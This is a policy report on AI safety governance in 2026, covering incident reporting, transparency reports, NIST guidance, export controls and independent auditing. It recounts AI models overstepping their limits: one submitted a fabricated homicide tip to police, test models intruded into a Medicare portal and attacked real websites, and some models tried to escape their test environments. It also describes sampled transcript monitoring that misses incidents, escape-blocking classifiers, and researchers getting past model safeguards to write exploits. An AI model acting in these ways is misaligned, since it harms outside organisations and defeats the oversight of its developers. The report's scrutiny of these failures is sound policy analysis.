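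OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September they emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the message for almost 36 hours, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports the prime minister's anger at the delay. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the intrusion and its response.

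The second case was less serious. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, one of which described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade the model to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but did not forbid it to submit forms. The model submitted a tip saying it had seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page gave no description of a suspect.

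The police system marked the tip as spam, and no detective received it. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them.

| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 19 June | 18 July |
| Developer finds it | By 12 August, up to 54 days later | 28 September, 72 days later |
| Developer tells the agency affected | 10 September, at least 29 days after finding it | 7 October, 9 days after finding it |
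| Within 15 days of discovery? | No | Yes |
| Within 72 hours of discovery? | No | No |

(Anthropic's own report gives 8 October for the notice to the police, which doesn't change the answers.)

The total delays were almost the same, 83 and 81 days, but Anthropic would have met California's deadline because it found the problem so late. When a deadline runs from discovery, companies get no credit for looking harder, and a developer that doesn't look for problems would never miss it. Most of the delay in both cases may have come before discovery, and a shorter reporting deadline would not have reduced that part.

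The laws probably didn't require either incident to be reported. SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" mainly by death, injury or a catastrophic risk materialising. The definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Neither incident seems to fit. New York's act wasn't yet in force. The closest match in Europe is the five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. It might have applied to the Medicare intrusion, though there is the same doubt about internal models as in the Hugging Face case.

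The general deadlines require companies to tell a regulator, so in the Australian case even a timely report would have gone to an emergency office in California, which couldn't repair a website in Canberra. The guidance's examples of who should receive reports also omit the victim. A duty to tell the affected organisation promptly, through a contact that someone monitors, would have helped more in both cases than any change to the deadlines.

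### Why detection took so long

Developers had built their monitoring mainly to cover customers' use of their models. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations. It watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but its software generally checked only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. If a company checks 1% of transcripts at random, it has a 99% chance of missing any particular incident.

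Checking everything later is possible but slow. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for tests in which models had reached the open internet. The test environment was misconfigured, so the models had internet access even though their instructions said they did not. One of them attacked a real company's website in four runs. With so few cases among so many transcripts, false alarms are an even bigger problem than in the invented example.

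Anthropic has since added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking an escape attempt is better than reporting it faster, because it can prevent the incident. The company says that in tests, its new tools blocked all the cases in its October report, although it had designed the tools with those cases in mind.

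OpenAI's own reporting rule is now broader than any of the laws. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September the company introduced a process for staff to report safety issues internally. The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (Hürriyet Daily News). The Medicare case clearly meets that standard. A month later the company disclosed four more incidents. It rated two as "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them for months, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

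### What belongs in a transparency report

A transparency report gives outsiders a regular account of a model's risks and how the developer manages them. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommended a new one with each major version. Each report should describe the methods and results of tests before and after release, the safeguards for each way of accessing the model, relevant facts about the training data, and how the developer decided to release the model. Companies that build on the model also need to know which precautions they should take. For example, an app maker should know if the developer's classifiers run only on the developer's service.

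California's SB 53 makes part of this a legal requirement. A frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and state the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

Some details should stay out of public reports. A full list of the questions in a weapons test could help an attacker and would also spoil the test. Details of a working jailbreak or an unrepaired flaw in someone else's server could help an attacker too. Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organisations from *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), partly to avoid exposing weaknesses and partly because those organisations had asked it to.

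The first of those reasons no longer applies once the organisation has fixed the flaw. The second is weaker when the organisation is a public agency, because citizens may want to know that a model got into its systems. Anthropic also wrote that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", which readers can't check without knowing where they happened. SB 53 offers a reasonable compromise for the reports it requires. A company may remove sensitive details, but it must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and it must keep the full version for five years.

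Studies of published reports have found larger gaps than these. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, gave 13 companies an average of about 41 points out of 100 in December 2025. The 2024 average was 58, but the scores aren't directly comparable because the researchers changed the companies and the criteria. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, and how people use the models and with what effects. Anyone trying to judge how common misuse is would need the information about use and effects.

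A report can also contain many results without supporting its conclusion. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked the safety practices of AI companies, examined reports by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). He found that the companies often published high scores on biology or hacking tests and then said that the model was not dangerous, without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion or what score would have changed it. Publishing this reasoning would give an attacker little help, so safety is not a good reason to omit it.

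The timing of publication also matters. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the first report on it about three weeks later, when many people were already using the model and critics could no longer influence the decision to release it.

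## Who checks developers, and when the guidance binds them

Test results and safety reports restrain a developer only if someone outside the company can act on them. NIST AI 800-1 is a voluntary draft, so NIST can't enforce it. But customers, legislators and courts can make voluntary guidance binding on a company.

### How voluntary guidance gains force

A customer can make guidance binding by writing it into a contract. NIST's Special Publication 800-171, for example, lists ways to protect sensitive government information on contractors' computers. NIST can't force companies to adopt these practices, but the Defense Department told its suppliers to do so by the end of 2017. A supplier that falsely says it complies can face a fraud claim, and in 2024 Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million to settle one. Agencies that buy AI models could do the same with NIST AI 800-1. They don't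 seem to have done so, and the guidance would be awkward to put in a contract while it remains a stalled draft.

An agreement can also bind a company to its own safety promises. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, helped approve OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico article, explains that Bonta signed a binding agreement requiring security commitments from the company. One was to keep an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security. OpenAI can rewrite its safety framework at any time, but dropping the committee would break the agreement.

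Legislators can refer to guidance in a statute. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially follows NIST's generative AI companion to the Risk Management Framework. Companies in Texas still don't have to follow NIST's advice, but ignoring it is now riskier for them.

California's SB 53 can similarly make guidance binding in two ways. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it incorporates national and international standards, and if it writes NIST's practices into that framework, the state can penalise it for abandoning them. The state's emergency office may also accept federal guidance on incident reporting in place of California's own rules. A developer that chooses this option and then departs from the federal guidance breaks state law.

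### Reasonable care and the suit against OpenAI

In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. Published guidance is useful evidence of what careful companies do, but a defendant that followed it can still lose.

The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper*. In 1928, two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off the East Coast. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but in 1932 an appeals court held the tugs' owner liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. AI companies therefore can't rely on the defence that their competitors were no more careful.

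The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later put the idea into a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the harm. Suppose better isolation for a hacking test costs $2 million and prevents a break-in that has a 1% chance of happening and would cost $300 million. The expected loss is $3 million, so a court using the formula would find the company negligent for not paying. Courts rarely have such clean numbers, and with AI they face the same trouble as everyone else in estimating P.

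California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. NIST AI 800-1 would help the state only modestly in proving this, because it includes no practice for containing a model during a test. NIST and its partner agencies published guidance on agents' unauthorised actions in October, too late to show what OpenAI should have done in July.

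OpenAI's own records may be stronger evidence. Its staff looked into a security alert in June and let the test continue. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

Other states are also pressing OpenAI. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, published by the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, 15 states argue that the model ran without adequate safeguards or oversight. Their statement calls the model "released", although OpenAI had used it only internally.

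Florida had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT on 1 June, before the break-in. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability and deceptive practices among the grounds. Strict liability would be the hardest on AI companies because a defendant can lose even after taking reasonable care. Following every practice in NIST's guidance therefore might not help.

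Lawsuits are a limited way to enforce guidance. They usually begin after the harm, and many end in a settlement that leaves the legal question open. They also give a company's lawyers a reason to discourage staff from writing down doubts about a model, which works against the record-keeping NIST recommends.

### The voluntary review under Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 created a federal review that developers can decline. The text in Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gives the main decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems. The process has four steps:

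1. Agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking ability.
2. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, decides how able a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model" and which models qualify.
3. The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to give operators of critical infrastructure early access.

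The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence for AI models. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can't use the order to challenge the result.

The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary in form but with substantial machinery behind it. The Congressional Research Service notes that major developers might refuse to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, and 30 days might not be enough to find the risks. Storing sensitive details about many models in federal systems would also make those systems attractive to spies.

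The NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that nobody outside the process can catch its mistakes. She suggests letting federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, and government agencies would still make the final decisions. The extra time would matter in a 30-day review, but this would be an inexpensive way to make a secret test more credible.

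### A framework that only some companies have seen

The order gave agencies 60 days to work out the details of the review. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but said nothing about its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House planned to discuss the framework with industry the next day. More than five weeks later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the public still had not seen it.

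Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked for the framework's release. One objection to the secrecy is that start-ups can't prepare for criteria they haven't seen. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules, and notes that open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview.

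The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. Its page on the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), says the review applies to certain models whose code is not public. If that is right, the review does not cover the leading open-weight models.

The government rejected the request on 30 October, despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that officials sent to Protect Democracy. They had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government cited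 exemptions for classified information, for information that other statutes protect, and for internal or legally privileged material. The White House does not appear to have published the framework since.

It makes sense to keep the hacking test secret, because a developer could train a model to do badly on questions it had seen. That reasoning doesn't apply to the legal basis of the review or the criteria for choosing partners. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article on the legal site Lawfare, adds that outsiders don't know whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which often tests American models before release.

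### The order that took Fable and Mythos offline

On 12 June, ten days after President Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's law firm alert *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

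Another American company had warned officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, calls these findings the Amazon report. According to Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models.

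The letter restricted only foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Congressional Research Service therefore simplifies slightly when it describes the letter as requiring Anthropic to suspend access. On 26 June, the department exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

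In the meantime, Anthropic had trained new classifiers to block the techniques in the Amazon report. The company told CyberScoop that the classifiers worked 99.9% of the time and that CAISSI, then still called CAISI, had stress-tested them. It also expected them to block harmless programming requests more often. The government had therefore got a stronger safeguard within three weeks, and no voluntary guideline had produced one so quickly.

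The legal basis was much weaker. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is generally not an export, because the customer receives no code or technology. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay, treats it as unsettled whether an AI company exports anything when someone abroad types a prompt and gets a reply. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a court to cancel the order, but the department lifted the controls before any ruling, so the case may not settle the question.

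The effect on other developers was immediate. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the change "bad news", and cites an Axios report that the administration approved a wider launch on 8 July.

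The Center, a left-leaning think tank, concludes in an article also written by Conner that the scheme is voluntary in name only. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But it objects that a president who can approve models one at a time, in secret, could favour companies he likes and punish those he doesn't. The worry is plausible because the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over military uses of its models.

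OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate, and two cases don't prove that every developer now needs permission. Still, a company deciding whether to accept a 30-day review would have to consider what happened to Anthropic.

### CAISSI's money and independence

CAISI is the obvious body to do this checking in public, but it is small and has had little stable leadership. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. In April, the government hired a director and fired him within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also been acting director.

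Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. Critics worry that officials could change or suppress findings inconvenient to the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but more money would not make the centre's findings more believable if the White House could edit them.

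The centre stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and members of Congress began asking why in August. The same story goes too far in saying that the centre has stopped publishing its research. Even the safety reports may not have stopped entirely, because NIST lists an evaluation of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August. In late November, NIST's main page still featured the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from June.

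The centre has continued to publish documents about methods, including its October guidance on AI agent incidents and its 24 November draft on uplift studies. It still tells others how to test models but publishes little about what its own tests find.

All the 2026 evaluations that NIST lists are of Chinese models. The public can read how the US government compares DeepSeek's model with OpenAI's, but has no similar report on whether a new OpenAI model is safe to release. The centre also tests American models, but the Congressional Research Service notes that its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for publishing the results. It adds that some frontier companies had not signed an agreement.

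The centre's test results would also carry more weight if it did not have to defend the companies it tests against foreign regulation.

### Binding rules in Europe and the states

The EU AI Act is the strictest of the laws now in force. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under it since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties began.

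The Code of Practice is voluntary, but under the Act a company that signs it can use it to show that it meets the Act's requirements. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties and must show that it meets them in some other way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so the Commission will probably ask it for more evidence that it complies.

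The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through outside experts. The Commission can order a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

American penalties are much smaller. Only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53, for up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act sets a similar maximum for a first violation. These amounts are trivial for the largest developers, so the publicity of a lawsuit may deter them more than the penalty.

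| | When it applies | Check by someone outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | The AI Office can evaluate models; signatories of the Code also use independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | None required; large developers describe how they use outside assessors |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | No audit required; a new state office receives reports |
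| Illinois SB 315 | From 1 January 2027 | Annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 |

SB 53 relies partly on employees to reveal problems. It protects staff who work on serious risks if they report a danger to the authorities, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. Such reporting could be more effective than any published report, because an employee may know which test results the company left out.

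Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests in its framework and had two people approve access to the model weights, but has no accepted standard for judging whether the framework's thresholds are sensible.

Auditors have a conflict of interest when the companies they audit pay them. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, so Andersen had a lot to lose from upsetting its client. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts, and Congress then created a public board to inspect auditors of listed companies. AI auditing has no such board, and the few people with the right skills often hope to work for the companies they would be auditing.

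All three state laws could also be temporary. In his December 2025 order on a national AI policy, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and several federal proposals would override some of them.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The two companies have begun letting outsiders work inside them before any law requires it. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

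OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The organisations each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

METR's first results show that this access is worth having. In November, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An outsider with only the public report could not have found this. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it might help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

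METR's staff have less power than bank examiners. A bank can't refuse to admit an examiner, and a regulator can order it to change its practices or even close it. METR's staff are there because Anthropic invited them, and they can't delay a release. They can publish a critical report, but that matters more to a company that depends on its reputation for safety than to one that doesn't. The developers that most need examining are also the least likely to invite outside examiners.

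### The arguments over making the rules compulsory

Supporters of voluntary rules point out that the science is still changing quickly. If Congress had written the best tests of 2023 into law, companies might still be running tests that every leading model now passes. NIST can revise a guideline in months, while Congress may take years to change a statute.

They also argue that companies share more with someone who can't punish them. Aviation offers some evidence for this. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty if the violation was accidental. Pilots have filed a huge number of reports that the regulator might not have received otherwise. However, this system works alongside binding rules, including requirements that airlines maintain their engines.

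Competition is another concern, because American law would not bind Chinese developers and strict rules might mainly slow the companies that are easiest to supervise.

The case for binding rules starts with developers' incentives. A company can change a promise that becomes expensive to keep, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. Careful companies also spend time and money on voluntary measures that their competitors can skip. In September 2026, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" as part of a voluntary safety pact. The Associated Press reported that his administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

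The break-in at Hugging Face strengthened this case. OpenAI had an agreement with the government's testing centre, a safety framework and experienced security staff, but it was still slow to understand what its agents were doing. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, called companies' voluntary reports insufficient. Arnold wants compulsory incident reporting, the power to investigate serious cases and more insight into how companies use models internally. None of these measures would require agreement on a perfect test, so the argument about immature science hardly applies to them.

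The suspension of Fable and Mythos also weakens the case for keeping the guidance voluntary. No statute covers AI models, but the government still forced a company to withdraw them, using an export law whose reach is in doubt. Developers had no published standard to meet beforehand and no clear procedure for getting the decision reversed. A licensing law would probably be slower and might face free-speech challenges under the First Amendment, but companies could read its requirements in advance.

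In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported in principle letting the government block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company was circulating a confidential bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web, the bill would limit this power to cases where the government could show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override some state laws and would not require evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

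The June order might well have failed that test. The Commerce Department had a serious fear that foreign intelligence services could use the models, but it would have struggled to prove that a catastrophe was imminent. Under the bill, Fable would probably have stayed online while Anthropic fixed its safeguards. That would have been better for customers, but it would have left a known jailbreak in a powerful hacking model available for up to three weeks.

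The Center for American Progress instead proposes letting the executive branch restrict a model temporarily. The executive branch would have to disclose the restriction, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overturn it. This approach seems better suited to cyber risks, where a delay of a few days can matter and officials may have to act on incomplete evidence. The time limit would be important, because a temporary restriction that officials can keep renewing is hard to tell apart from a ban.

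An emergency power would still not ensure that anyone tests a model before its release. The Congressional Research Service lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, a 2025 House bill, among the proposals that would require some testing before deployment. Such a law could require an independent evaluation and leave the methods to guidance that NIST can update. Congress would also have to pay for it. On $10 million a year, CAISI could not check every new frontier model, and independent evaluators can do so only if developers are required to give them access.
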